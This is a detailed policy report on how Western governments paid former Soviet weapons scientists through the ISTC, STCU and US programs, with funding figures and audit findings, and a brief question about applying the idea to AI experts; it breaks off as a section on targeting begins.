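# Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work, and whether the same could keep AI expertise from rogue actors

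## Why Western governments feared that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their knowledge

Redirection means paying people with weapons expertise to do civilian work, so that they neither continue weapons work nor sell what they know. In the best-known case, after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada paid former Soviet weapons experts to do civilian research. They did this mainly through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, a sister center in Ukraine and several American programs. The United States alone spent more than $1.2 billion through 2008, according to *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011), an excerpt from Weiner's book on four of the American programs.

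The experts had worked on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, known as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), or on the missiles that deliver them. Western officials called the danger "brain drain". The phrase usually means any loss of scientists to other countries or careers, but this report uses it only for the movement of weapons expertise to a state or group that would misuse it, whether the expert emigrates, works from home or teaches.

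### The weapons complex and its closed cities

The Soviet Union had a scientific work force of 1.5 million people in 1991, and as much as 80 percent of its research budget went to military projects, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Russia's Science Crisis*. Several hundred institutes worked on weapons of mass destruction. The biological program alone had five military laboratories and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, including Biopreparat, ostensibly a pharmaceutical company. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the program's full extent became known only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

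The core of the nuclear complex lay in ten closed cities, which outsiders could not enter without permission. Two of them, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, housed the design laboratories, roughly equivalent to Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. Their residents were isolated but lived well by Soviet standards. *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes a population whose material wants were "very well catered to" until the state ran out of money.

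A scientist whose institute lost its budget had no other funder to turn to. Loren Graham's *Science in the New Russia* (2003) explains that the central government funded fundamental research through block grants, which institute directors divided up, and that there were no fellowships or grants that individual researchers could apply for. The state was also the only customer for weapons work.

### The fall in funding and pay

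State funding for science in Russia dropped by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to a 2004 lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Livermore (summarized in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*). Graham estimates that it fell roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999.

Institute directors described their loss of funding to a US National Research Council committee that visited Russia and Ukraine in 1995 and 1996. The committee's report, *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), gives their accounts in its opening chapter, *Introduction and Background*. Arzamas-16 claimed to receive about a quarter of its pre-1991 state budget. The Ioffe Institute, a civilian physics institute in St. Petersburg, spent 25 percent of its money on salaries in 1991 and 40 to 50 percent on research and equipment. By 1995, salaries took 65 percent, utilities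 and other infrastructure 25 percent, and research and equipment 5 to 7 percent. Its director thought the whole budget had shrunk to about a twentieth of its 1991 level in real terms, though the committee could not tell what he had included in the comparison.

Even the salaries that absorbed these budgets were very low. Committee members repeatedly heard that a mid-level researcher earned $100 a month. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated in May 1994 that a scientist needed $300 to $400 a month to live on. Pay also often came late. Staff at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 went without pay for two months in the late spring of 1993, held protest rallies in June, and then began to receive wages again. At that time, a Doctor of Sciences, a rank that required several more years of research than a Western doctorate, earned less than a railroad conductor. Superiors told laboratory staff that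 they should grow their own vegetables.

The hardship continued after Western money arrived in 1994. Weiner reports that Vladimir Nechai, the director of a leading nuclear weapons institute, killed himself in October 1996. His employees had gone five months without pay, and their wages, when paid, averaged about $30 a month.

### How many people held dangerous knowledge

The most often cited estimate is that 30,000 to 75,000 highly trained senior scientists worked at the weapons institutes when the Soviet Union collapsed. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, attributed this estimate in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) to officials of the science centers, the ISTC and its Ukrainian counterpart. GAO added that precise figures were not available and that the range left out thousands of junior scientists and technicians.

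The estimate is therefore an educated guess by the organizations that handed out the money. Its meaning also changed. In 2001 it referred to people who had worked at the institutes in 1991, many of whom then lost pay or work. In 2003, GAO testimony under the same title described it as the number of senior scientists whom the collapse had left without full-time employment. The earlier document does not support this much stronger claim, since the design laboratories kept most of their people, though on miserable pay.

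The National Research Council's chapter *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* reports an older ISTC estimate that it received from Glenn Schweitzer, the center's first executive director. He estimated that in Russia alone, 10,000 to 20,000 scientists, engineers and technicians had formed the core of WMD research, and another 40,000 to 50,000 people knew things that could interest a rogue state. The total of 50,000 to 70,000 is well within the later range, but it includes technicians and leaves out Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

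Intelligence agencies and defense ministries focused on smaller groups, defined by what people could do or had seen. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, testified in January 1992 that nearly a million former Soviet citizens took part in producing nuclear weapons, but that only one or two thousand could design them. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* cites his testimony and an estimate of the number of specialists in plutonium and enriched uranium, the materials a bomb requires. The British government defined its group by access to secrets in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1992).

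| Who falls inside the estimate | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in Soviet nuclear weapons production | nearly 1,000,000 | CIA, cited by the Heritage Foundation |
| Senior scientists at Soviet WMD institutes | 30,000–75,000 | science center officials, cited by GAO |
| Others in Russia with knowledge of interest to rogue states | 40,000–50,000 | ISTC, cited by the National Research Council |
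| Core WMD researchers, engineers and technicians in Russia | 10,000–20,000 | ISTC, cited by the National Research Council |
| Scientists with some knowledge of nuclear weapons production | 10,000–15,000 | British government, in Hansard |
| People experienced in plutonium production or uranium enrichment | 3,000–5,000 | cited by the Heritage Foundation |
| Scientists with access to the most sensitive nuclear information | 2,000–3,000 | British government, in Hansard |
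| People able to design a nuclear weapon | 1,000–2,000 | CIA, cited by the Heritage Foundation |

Program staff could in principle identify everyone in the bottom rows by name, but they could not calculate what share of the second row they had reached because estimates of its size varied too widely. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded science center projects in 2000, or 22 percent of the low estimate for that row and 9 percent of the high one.

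The small groups may leave out some people who posed a threat, however. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), in a briefing for the research organization RAND, argue that the threat extended past scientists to skilled technicians, retirees and key administrative and support staff. One reason to count technicians is that they have tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and from colleagues, and that written instructions do not convey, so a designer who understands a bomb thoroughly may still need a machinist to make one.

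### The assumption behind the programs

According to Weiner, the American effort rested on the premise that a financially desperate weapons scientist is a proliferation risk. This premise combines five claims, any of which can be false even if the others are true. The scientist must be in need, he must be willing to sell his knowledge, there must be a buyer, and he must be able to transfer something the buyer can use. For redirection to help, a payment must also change what he does.

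Need is the best documented of the five, but it was not greatest where the danger was greatest. The National Research Council found that institutes under the ministries of defense and atomic energy had downsized less severely than those of the Academy of Sciences. Arzamas-16 went from about 25,000 staff in the 1980s to 20,000 in the mid-1990s, while several other institutes lost half their people. Those who kept their jobs at Arzamas-16 were poor and, by all accounts, bitter.

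It is harder to infer from poverty that scientists were willing to sell their knowledge, since a poor scientist had other options. A memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, mentions reports of nuclear physicists looking for work as tram drivers. Institute directors told the National Research Council that many of their best people had left for commercial jobs inside Russia. Only slightly over 2,000 people a year emigrated from the Russian science sector from 1990 through 1993. Of 35,000 emigrants from all sectors in the second half of 1992, 67 held candidate degrees, roughly equivalent to a Western doctorate, and seven held the higher Russian doctorate. These official counts were limited and missed people who went abroad on temporary contracts, but they make a mass flight of weapons designers seem unlikely.

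Two working Russian nuclear physicists said on French television in March 1993 that they saw nothing wrong with helping Iraq or Libya get the bomb. That same month, Vladimir Belugin, the scientific director of Arzamas-16, said that his laboratory had lost no one despite many proposals from the Middle East. By late June, after rallies over unpaid wages, he warned that it was risky to let such a facility suffer. The Office of Technology Assessment took his change of tone seriously but noted that he might be trying to frighten the United States into sending more aid. Much of the testimony about the danger came from people who stood to gain if the West believed it.

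Western governments feared that the scientists would sell to rogue actors, which here means terrorist groups, criminal groups and hostile minor regimes, but not rival great powers. The distinction mattered because stipends for needy scientists do not stop transfers that a government permits, and Russian missile and nuclear experts were believed to be helping China, apparently with their own government's knowledge. In the early 1990s, most officials were chiefly worried about sales to Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

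Iran, Iraq and North Korea would have gained different amounts from a foreign expert. Gates (1992), in *1992 Congressional Hearings*, judged that Iran wanted a nuclear weapon and was unlikely to have one before 2000 "barring significant technical input from abroad". The case for redirection rested almost entirely on preventing such input. Iraq still had its own nuclear scientists, and fissile material would have shortened its path to a weapon the most. North Korea was already close to a nuclear capability, in Gates's view, and was building facilities that could produce weapons-grade material without outside help.

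After the Soviet collapse, weapons experts could leave for a country of their choice, which removed one barrier to transferring their knowledge. In a PONARS Eurasia memo, Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber point out that the crisis increased opportunities to sell as well as incentives. A nuclear designer still could not build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. Biological weapons need far less equipment, and Gates thought Iraq could resume making agents within weeks. The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless considered nuclear and missile specialists the greater worry, because their skills had the fewest civilian uses. That ranking is based on need, and biologists would rank higher on ease of transfer. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) adds that skills among the former bioweapons workers ranged from world class to mediocre, so their number is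 a poor guide to what a buyer would have acquired.

The last claim, that a payment changes the choice, depends on what the same scientists would have done without the money. A grant of a few hundred dollars a month could lift a family out of hardship, but it could not outbid a government prepared to pay a foreign expert many times that. Redirection therefore makes most sense for scientists who would sell their knowledge only out of desperation, and nobody knew how many of those there were. In a later statement, *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, GAO acknowledged the inherent difficulty of judging how American aid affected scientists' motivations.

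In February 1993, a year before the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) opened, the CIA told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that most reported transfers from the former Soviet Union looked like scams, hoaxes or exaggerations, and that it did not believe anyone had sold nuclear weapons design information. In 1994, the Office of Technology Assessment also knew of no confirmed migration of nuclear expertise. If sales were rare or absent before the main program began, their rarity afterwards does little to show that it worked. That rarity is also weak evidence against the program, because a single successful sale could have been catastrophic, and governments had good reason to guard against one even if they could not say how likely it was.

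The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because building and adapting powerful AI systems also depends partly on the skill of people, and a rogue actor might try to hire them. It is unclear whether the five claims hold for AI experts, starting with the claim about need. Four kinds of evidence bear on the answer: audits and program records, surveys and statistical comparisons of funded and unfunded scientists, documented cases of expertise offered or sold, and theory about what one expert can pass on to another.

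## How the science centers and related programs paid weapons scientists

The ministries that employed Soviet weapons scientists could forbid contact with foreigners, so Western governments set up the programs with the consent of the scientists' own governments. This gave donors access to thousands of experts but limited whom they could pay and how much they could learn about them.

### The agreement behind the Moscow center

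The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed on 27 November 1992 to set up the ISTC. The ISTC agreement (1992) made the center an intergovernmental organization that could sign contracts, own property and go to court, and required each party to facilitate the center's work at home. Its job was to develop, approve, finance and monitor civilian research projects, mainly at institutes in Russia.

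The center's first objective was to give weapons scientists the chance to turn to peaceful work. The National Research Council's *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center* (1996) lists the parties' wider aims of helping the former Soviet states move to market economies, supporting research in fields such as energy and nuclear safety, and bringing the region's scientists into the international community. A study of polluted soil could serve those wider aims whether or not anyone on the team would have sold secrets, so donors could call a project a success without knowing whether it had reduced the danger of brain drain.

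The center took almost 16 months to get from a signed agreement to a working statute. The agreement had not entered into force by the end of 1993, and the parties signed a protocol in Moscow on 27 December to apply it provisionally. The Governing Board then adopted ISTC's *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* (1994) on 17 March 1994, and the first grants followed that year. The program had been agreed but was not yet paying anyone during the wage protests at the two nuclear design laboratories in June 1993.

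The four founders sat on the Governing Board, which met two or three times a year and approved every project. One more seat rotated among the other former Soviet states whose scientists could apply. An executive director and a secretariat ran the center day to day. The funding parties supplied most of the senior managers, but almost all the staff who handled projects were Russian. The State Department told GAO in 2001 that most of these staff were former Soviet weapons scientists.

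### One grant, from proposal to final report

To apply for a grant, a team at an institute wrote a workplan and named the people who would carry it out. The team sent the proposal through its institute to the national government, not to the center. The government had to agree to the project in writing and also certified that the senior scientists on the list had weapons expertise.

This first step gave the host government a veto. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defense never submitted a proposal to the ISTC, so donors could not reach their scientists through the center. Ukraine ran its own state security review. By 15 May 1996 its scientists had written 346 proposals for the sister center in Kyiv, and 128 had passed that review, according to the National Research Council's *The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine* (1996).

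Each participant who had worked on weapons also chose a code for that work. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reproduces the lists. The ISTC had nine nuclear codes, including ones for detonators, the separation of uranium and plutonium, and "basic knowledge of nuclear weapons design". It also had codes for chemical and biological weapons, missiles, lasers and accelerators. The Ukrainian center used a single code for everything nuclear and a zero for people without a weapons background. The institute's director and then the ministry above him certified the declaration, but center officials could not check it independently. The codes recorded subject but not skill, so a chief designer and a junior colleague in the same department could have had the same one.

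The secretariat next checked that the proposal was complete and forwarded it to the donors, which each chose projects separately. Only the United States reviewed every proposal at both centers, about 1,000 a year. A group from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy looked for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute that worked with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field. Scientists at the American national laboratories judged the research and sent each proposal to two or three specialists. The laboratory scientists and the State Department wanted former senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each project's team, but the United States sometimes shared the cost of a project with fewer if another donor wanted it.

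In a further review, officials checked whether the research itself could help a weapons program. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also considered whether a grant might keep open a weapons institute that would otherwise have cut back its research for lack of funds. Biology was the hardest to judge, because the same experiment can often serve defense or attack.

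Most acceptable proposals went unfunded for lack of money. Before the ISTC board met in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria and funded 31. It favored proposals with the most senior scientists, the best science or an institute of particular concern, and it could fund a scientifically weak project because of the institute alone.

After the board's approval, a center staff member worked out a detailed agreement with the team. Donors could add conditions at this stage, such as an American collaborator or more travel to the West. A donor owed nothing until it had approved the final text and the executive director had signed it.

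The scientists then filled in timesheets, and every quarter the institute sent the center a financial and a technical report. After checking the financial report, the center paid each participant tax-free into a personal bank account. Unlike the Soviet block grants, this pay never went through the institute's director. The institute could receive no more than 10 percent of the project's cost, for overheads such as heat and electricity. The center also bought computers and laboratory supplies for the team and imported equipment duty-free.

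At least once during a project, a technical specialist and an accountant from the center spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared timesheets with the financial reports and looked at prototypes or data. The agreements required the center to give the institute 20 to 35 days' notice. Western collaborators gave the center a second opinion on the work, and auditors from the US Department of Defense examined a selection of American-funded projects each year. The team submitted a final technical report when the project ended. The center carried out 229 final financial audits in 2001, according to ISTC's *2001 Annual Report*.

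These controls applied only to the days a scientist charged to the project. The agreements did not forbid participants from continuing to work for their institutes, and in Russia that work could include nuclear weapons research. A designer at Arzamas-16 could therefore spend part of the year on a civilian grant and the rest on warheads without breaking any rule. The center could promise donors that it paid for civilian work, but not that the scientists had stopped working on weapons.

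### What the scientists earned and what they worked on

Science center officials told GAO in 2001 that a senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day. This was generous, since the average worker then earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine, but few people received it all year. The ISTC paid 22,704 people $29.9 million in 2001 for 1,323,691 days of work. On average, each person worked 58 days at $22.55 a day and earned about $1,315 for the year. Someone who worked the permitted maximum of 220 days at that rate would have earned almost $5,000. More than a third of participants worked 25 days or fewer.

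For most participants, a grant supplemented their salary, and they remained employees of the weapons institute. The average of $1,315 a year was about $110 a month, slightly more than a mid-level researcher's whole monthly salary in the mid-1990s, so a grant could double a poor scientist's income. In 2005, according to ISTC figures, 24,984 people shared $43.9 million, which raised the average to about $1,760.

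The 280 projects that the center approved in 2001 had an average budget of about $271,000, usually spread over more than one year. If half of that went to pay, it would have paid for about 6,000 days of work, or a full year for 27 people. Because most participants worked part-time, a project of that size could employ many more than 27. Annual counts of "scientists redirected" therefore suggest more labor than the projects paid for. The 22,704 people counted in 2001 did the work of 6,020 full-time staff.

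Three projects under way in 2005 give an idea of how far the research was from weapons work. The United States paid the institute at Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, to build a test stand on which explosive-driven generators produce a pulse of current that crushes a metal cylinder inward. Scientists from Los Alamos joined the Russians there for three experiments on how materials fail under shock. The subject is close to the physics that bomb designers know best, which made it attractive to them but also meant that such proposals needed a proliferation review. Japan funded six years of work on an observatory in Kamchatka that looked for electromagnetic signs of coming earthquakes, and the project produced about 60 papers. The European Union paid a team in Kyrgyzstan to use its knowledge of explosives to predict how an underwater charge would break a sheet of ice two meters thick.

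The center's founding agreement, as printed by the National Academies Press, also let it accept money from companies and other private bodies, and from 1997 it sought their funding through its Partner Program. The German company Bayer funded six projects in chemistry and pharmacology. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu signed a five-year contract with the Ioffe Institute in St. Petersburg, where more than 20 former missile specialists worked on materials that turn heat into electricity.

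Partners supplied $30.8 million of the $75.8 million in new ISTC project money in 2001. Many of these partners were government agencies, so the figure isn't evidence of a strong commercial market for the scientists' skills. By March 2001, private companies had put only $5.7 million into ISTC projects, while American agencies had added $21.7 million from budgets outside the main program. By 2011, donors of all kinds had put more than $1 billion into the ISTC, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011).

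### The sister center in Ukraine

Soviet engineers had done relatively little nuclear weapons work in Ukraine, but the republic was important for missiles, and its Yuzhnoye design office was the only Soviet missile design facility outside Russia. Ukrainian scientists were at least as short of money as their Russian colleagues. In March 1996 the journal Science reported that Ukraine's 90,000 researchers and support staff had received almost no state salary for five months.

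Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United States signed the agreement for the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU) on 25 October 1993, and it entered into force on 16 July 1994. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU)*, the source for these dates, describes the agreement as identical in substance to the ISTC's. The United States initially gave $15 million, Canada $5 million and Sweden $1.5 million. The European Union took Sweden's place in 1998. Uzbekistan, Georgia and Azerbaijan joined as recipients between 1997 and 2002, and Moldova followed. The two centers were legally independent, but Georgian and Uzbek scientists dealt with much the same procedures at the STCU as Russians did at the ISTC in Moscow.

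The STCU's board approved its first 12 projects, worth $1.6 million, in December 1995. Its managers emphasized the move to a market economy, and they used the drafting of proposals to teach scientists about peer review and competition for funds. The National Research Council committee thought this teaching worthwhile, but it noticed that few of the staff had much scientific expertise, and it worried that preventing proliferation might come second to changing attitudes. The committee also heard a complaint from the Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology, which had played a significant part in the Soviet weapons program. Institutes in Kyiv had won 29 of the first 49 grants, while many of Kharkiv's proposals were still waiting for the Ukrainian government's security review, which delayed money for the kind of institute donors most wanted to reach.

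Weapons specialists were still a clear majority on the projects for which NTI gives a breakdown. The 41 projects that the board approved in July 2001 were to employ 866 scientists, 636 of them from former WMD or missile programs. The research included an early test for breast cancer, a wind-powered water pump and a device for measuring vitamin D.

The center's lifetime total is less certain. *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026), a Ukrainian news article from Euromaidan Press, gives a figure of more than $470 million for nearly 2,400 projects. Older figures make this plausible. NTI counted about $109 million and more than 500 projects by June 2004. Reaching $470 million from there would take about $17 million a year, close to the $16.2 million that the board approved for 2025. But NTI's running totals are sometimes inconsistent, falling from $64.2 million in December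 2001 to $58.7 million a year later, perhaps because the second figure leaves out projects that partners paid for.

### Programs that American agencies ran themselves

The United States also ran redirection programs without other donors. The largest, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), began at the Department of Energy in 1994. The department wanted to supplement scientists' pay in the short term and create private-sector jobs for them in the long term, because a job might last after a grant ran out.

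The first IPP projects had no commercial side. The department quickly paired its national laboratories with Soviet weapons institutes in 447 projects, mainly to make contact and identify useful technology. Later projects needed an American company as a partner, and the company had to match the government's contribution in cash or in kind, such as with staff time and equipment. It also had to join an industry coalition, which charged dues based on company size and checked each proposal for the outline of a business plan. The engine maker Pratt and Whitney, for example, worked with the Paton Electric Welding Institute in Kyiv on repairing turbine parts.

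American laboratories proposed and supervised the projects, so there was a risk that they would use up the money themselves. The department therefore required that at least 65 percent of each project's funds go to Russia and the other recipient countries, as pay or for supplies, equipment and overhead. Congress capped the laboratories' share of the program's annual funds at 35 percent after fiscal year 1999. It also barred payments to anyone still working on chemical or biological weapons or on missiles to deliver them. As GAO describes it, the ban did not cover people still working on nuclear weapons, although most IPP projects involved nuclear specialists.

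IPP had no treaty of its own to exempt its payments from foreign taxes, so the Department of Energy sent the money through the ISTC, the STCU or the US Civilian Research and Development Foundation (CRDF), all of which were tax-exempt. Money sent through a science center went from the department's headquarters through two federal finance offices to the center, which paid the scientists every quarter. Payments through CRDF needed further approvals from a national laboratory and a procurement office. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed in 2007 said they had waited between three months and a year for their pay. These delays mattered because the program was meant for people who might sell secrets out of desperation.

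IPP project budgets varied less than the number of people each project paid. A $936,100 project to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine paid 24 people, while a $1 million search for useful biological compounds in Russia paid 152. The Energy Department's guidance called for at least 60 percent of participants to have had relevant weapons experience before 1991, whereas the State Department's rule was that half the team should be senior weapons scientists.

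The CRDF also gave its own grants. The US National Science Foundation created it in 1995 with Defense Department money and a gift from the financier George Soros's foundation. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, note that it often supported individual scientists, whereas the science centers supported teams. It was also far smaller than the centers, with $1.8 million in fiscal year 1998.

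The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which the Department of Energy started in 1998, tried to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities rather than pay scientists directly, and to help Russia shrink its weapons complex. Among other projects, it opened computer centers in Sarov and Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70), where weapons scientists could write software for foreign companies. The State Department added $1 million through the ISTC for equipment and training, and the ISTC expected three training projects at Snezhinsk to create about 60 full-time jobs. Even if all 60 jobs appeared, that was a small number for a city built around a weapons laboratory, and the State Department would have spent more than $16,000 on each. The initiative closed in September 2006, after its agreement with Russia expired without renewal.

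Programs under the Departments of Agriculture, Defense, State, and Health and Human Services helped biological and chemical institutes. Much of the money for biologists went through the science centers, and biotechnology received 39 percent of the ISTC's new project funds in 2001. By 2004 the State Department had grouped its share of this work with the science centers in a program that GAO lists as the Science Centers and Bio-Chem Redirection Program. The department said the program's ultimate aim was long-term civilian work, and in September 2004 it paid for a conference in Moscow to introduce former chemical weapons scientists to commercial partners (U.S. Department of State, 2004). The department's funding for work on weapons expertise was $52 million to $56 million a year from 2007 to 2009, according to *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise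 Assessment*, a US government program review.

In 2004 the Department of Energy extended IPP to Iraq and Libya at the State Department's request. In Iraq it approved 29 short projects on subjects such as radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat. Most had no commercial prospects, and the security situation ruled out longer projects.

Libya's government intended to keep paying its former weapons scientists, so the department concentrated on giving their workplaces a new purpose. Officials estimated that about 200 of the scientists posed a risk. The department helped the former nuclear research center at Tajura take up seawater desalination, but the American laboratories spent 97 percent of the money on management and oversight, and only about $24,000 reached Libya by May 2007. The program therefore provides little evidence about whether payments change what scientists do.

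| Program | Counted up to | Money | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC | October 1999 | $231 million | 835 |
| ISTC | April 2011 | over $1 billion | not given |
| STCU | December 1999 | $32.1 million | over 240 |
| STCU | January 2026 | over $470 million | nearly 2,400 |
| IPP | 2007 | about $309 million | 929, including drafts |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative | December 2000 | about $16 million | not given |
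| IPP in Iraq | May 2007 | about $2.7 million | 29 |
| IPP in Libya | May 2007 | $934,000 | 5 |

The figures for 1999 come from Parrish and Robinson, those for 2011 and 2026 from The Moscow Times and Euromaidan Press, and the rest from GAO in 2001 and GAO in 2007. The rows do not add up to a grand total because they cover different periods, and some agencies' money may appear twice because it reached scientists through the science centers.

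### Russia's withdrawal and the move to Kazakhstan

Russia, which hosted the ISTC, left it in the next decade. President Dmitry Medvedev's office announced in August 2010 that the country would leave in six months. Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, who had negotiated the center's establishment, said that its mission "has been accomplished" and that it had become a little outdated. A senior official of Russia's atomic energy agency had told GAO in 2007 that the country's scientists no longer posed a proliferation risk.

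Russia no longer needed the money. It held almost $500 billion in currency reserves and had come to see foreign aid as an embarrassment. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard's Belfer Center, pointed to a second motive, the Russian security service's long-standing worry that scientists on joint projects might let secrets slip. Neither motive is evidence of whether the center had prevented any sale of expertise. By 2010 Russia had enough oil wealth to pay its weapons scientists properly, so the danger that they would sell their knowledge would have receded even if the ISTC had achieved nothing.

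In April 2011 the ISTC's director, Adriaan van der Meer, was negotiating an orderly end to 355 Russian projects worth about $155 million. Projects worth another $95 million were to continue in other former Soviet states, The Moscow Times reported. These amounts understate the loss, because Russian institutes had led 210 of the 280 projects that the ISTC approved in 2001, and the main nuclear design laboratories were all in Russia.

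The center moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan, and the remaining parties gave it a new legal basis in the *Agreement Continuing the International Science and Technology Center*. The preamble cites a United Nations Security Council resolution that forbids states from helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The center was still concerned with weapons expertise, but it no longer had access to most of the people it was created for.

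### Russian accusations and American withdrawal

The STCU kept working in Kyiv, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it became a target of Russian propaganda. On 14 April of that year, Igor Kirillov, the head of Russia's nuclear, chemical and biological protection troops, claimed that the center's main function was to hand out grants for research that interested the Pentagon, including on biological weapons. Russia's state news agency, TASS, carried the claim in *Ukraine's STCU funded researches in US' interests, including on bio weapons* (2022).

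Kirillov cited project numbers and named diseases such as plague, tularemia and avian influenza, but the TASS story contains no evidence that anyone had worked on a weapon. The STCU had publicly recognized a Defense Department program as a partner in 2001, so the Pentagon's involvement was no secret. Research on dangerous pathogens is also an obvious civilian occupation for people who once studied them for military purposes. The STCU's Governing Board "unanimously condemned" what it called a Russian campaign of disinformation, according to Euromaidan Press. Kirillov still exploited a real weakness in the design of redirection. When a foreign government pays weapons experts for research near their old field, outsiders find it hard to tell a peaceful project from a military one.

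Washington's decision to leave the STCU, by contrast, came from a review of every international organization to which the United States belonged, which President Donald Trump ordered in February 2025. On 7 January 2026 he directed his government to withdraw from 66 of them as soon as possible, saying that membership was contrary to American interests. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the STCU but gives no specific reason for leaving it. The State Department also gave only general reasons publicly, describing the organizations as redundant, mismanaged or wasteful, among other faults.

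The ISTC is not on the list, although Trump's review of other organizations was still going on. American representatives had taken part in the STCU's board meeting in Moldova only four months earlier, which approved a research initiative led by the US National Science Foundation. The National Research Council's *Agreement to Establish a Science and Technology Center in Ukraine* (1996) provides for dividing the center's property if a member leaves. The European Union remained a funding party.

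## What program records and government audits show

The redirection programs counted the scientists they engaged and the projects they funded. The Department of Energy also counted the private-sector jobs it believed it had helped create. Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999) reports that IPP, the department's largest redirection program, had engaged more than 6,100 scientists. By April 2007, the department claimed totals of more than 16,770 scientists and 2,790 long-term jobs, according to GAO.

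None of these numbers measures how many sales of expertise the programs prevented, because that depends on what the scientists would have done without the payment. A biologist who would never have dealt with a foreign government adds as much to the total as one who was about to accept an offer. The totals also rise whenever a program spends money, whether or not the danger is still there.

The Energy Department's long-term targets had the same weakness. The department aimed to engage 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015 and to create private-sector jobs for 11,000 by 2019. To set these targets, it started from a 1991 estimate of 60,000 experts at risk, subtracted those other programs had reached and made assumptions about how many would leave the field. In 2006 it acknowledged that the population had fallen to about 35,000, but it kept the old targets. Meeting the first would have meant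 engaging the equivalent of almost half that population every year, in a country whose economy was growing.

### Favorable assessments

The National Research Council committee that visited Russia and Ukraine in 1995 and 1996 judged the ISTC favorably. Its members visited institutes and questioned their directors, so they could check whether the center had found real weapons scientists and whether its grants had arrived. But they had no way to tell what those scientists would have done without the grants, and many of the people they questioned hoped for more grants. The ISTC had also been making grants for only about two years. The committee had more reservations about the sister center in Ukraine and its emphasis on changing attitudes.

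Victor Alessi and Ronald Lehman defended the ISTC's record in a 1998 article in the magazine Arms Control Today. Lehman chaired the center's Governing Board, so the article is better read as the center's own case than as an independent review.

In 2004 the White House budget office rated the State Department's program "Moderately Effective" but gave it only 60 percent for results. The office scored every federal program out of 100, with results worth 50 points. The rating required at least 70 points, so the program, which earned 30 for results, must have earned at least 40 of the other 50 for purpose, planning and management. The reviewers were evidently more confident in the program's design and management than in its success at achieving its aims.

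### How much money reached the institutes

GAO's audits were less favorable, especially to the Energy Department. In its first audit of the department's IPP program, in 1999, GAO looked at 79 projects and 15 Russian defense institutes. Of the $63.5 million the program had spent by June 1998, $23.7 million, or 37 percent, went to institutes in the former Soviet Union. The rest stayed in the United States, mostly at the department's laboratories. GAO could not tell how much the scientists received, because their institutes first deducted overhead, taxes and other fees.

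GAO concluded that IPP had succeeded in employing weapons scientists on research projects but had not created the lasting commercial jobs it was meant to. Program officials did not always know how many scientists they were paying or whether these were the important ones. Some recipients were still working on Russian weapons of mass destruction, and some projects might have unintentionally provided defense-related information.

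Senator Jesse Helms reacted angrily, saying that American taxpayers were paying Russians who worked on "poison gas, biological agents and new nuclear weapons designs" (Acronym Institute, 1999). GAO reported only that some recipients did weapons work, not that this was typical.

According to the Arms Control Association, GAO recommended that the Energy Department send more of the money abroad, find out how the institutes spent it, seek an exemption from Russian taxes and collect accurate data on participants. Congress then capped the laboratories' share, and the department began paying scientists directly, stopped funding basic research and brought in Defense Department auditors.

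The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which the Energy Department had just started, soon had the same problem. GAO told the Senate in May 2001 that the program had spent about 70 percent of its money in the United States by the end of 2000 and had employed about 370 people in Russia.

IPP also left much of its money unspent, so that money did not help the scientists who needed it. At the start of fiscal year 2003 it held about $65 million from earlier years, more than three times the $20 million that Congress appropriated for that year. Some of the causes were trivial. For example, a project to develop a cheap artificial leg stalled for nearly a year because Russian customs rejected a badly labeled testing device. The Energy Department told GAO in 2007 that it had cut the unspent balance by more than half in two years, though by GAO's figures it fell by less than half, from about $48 million to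 $30 million.

### Whether it reached the right people

Targeting is the share of a program's money that reaches people who pose a proliferation risk. GAO examined it at the science centers in 2001 and at IPP in 2007.

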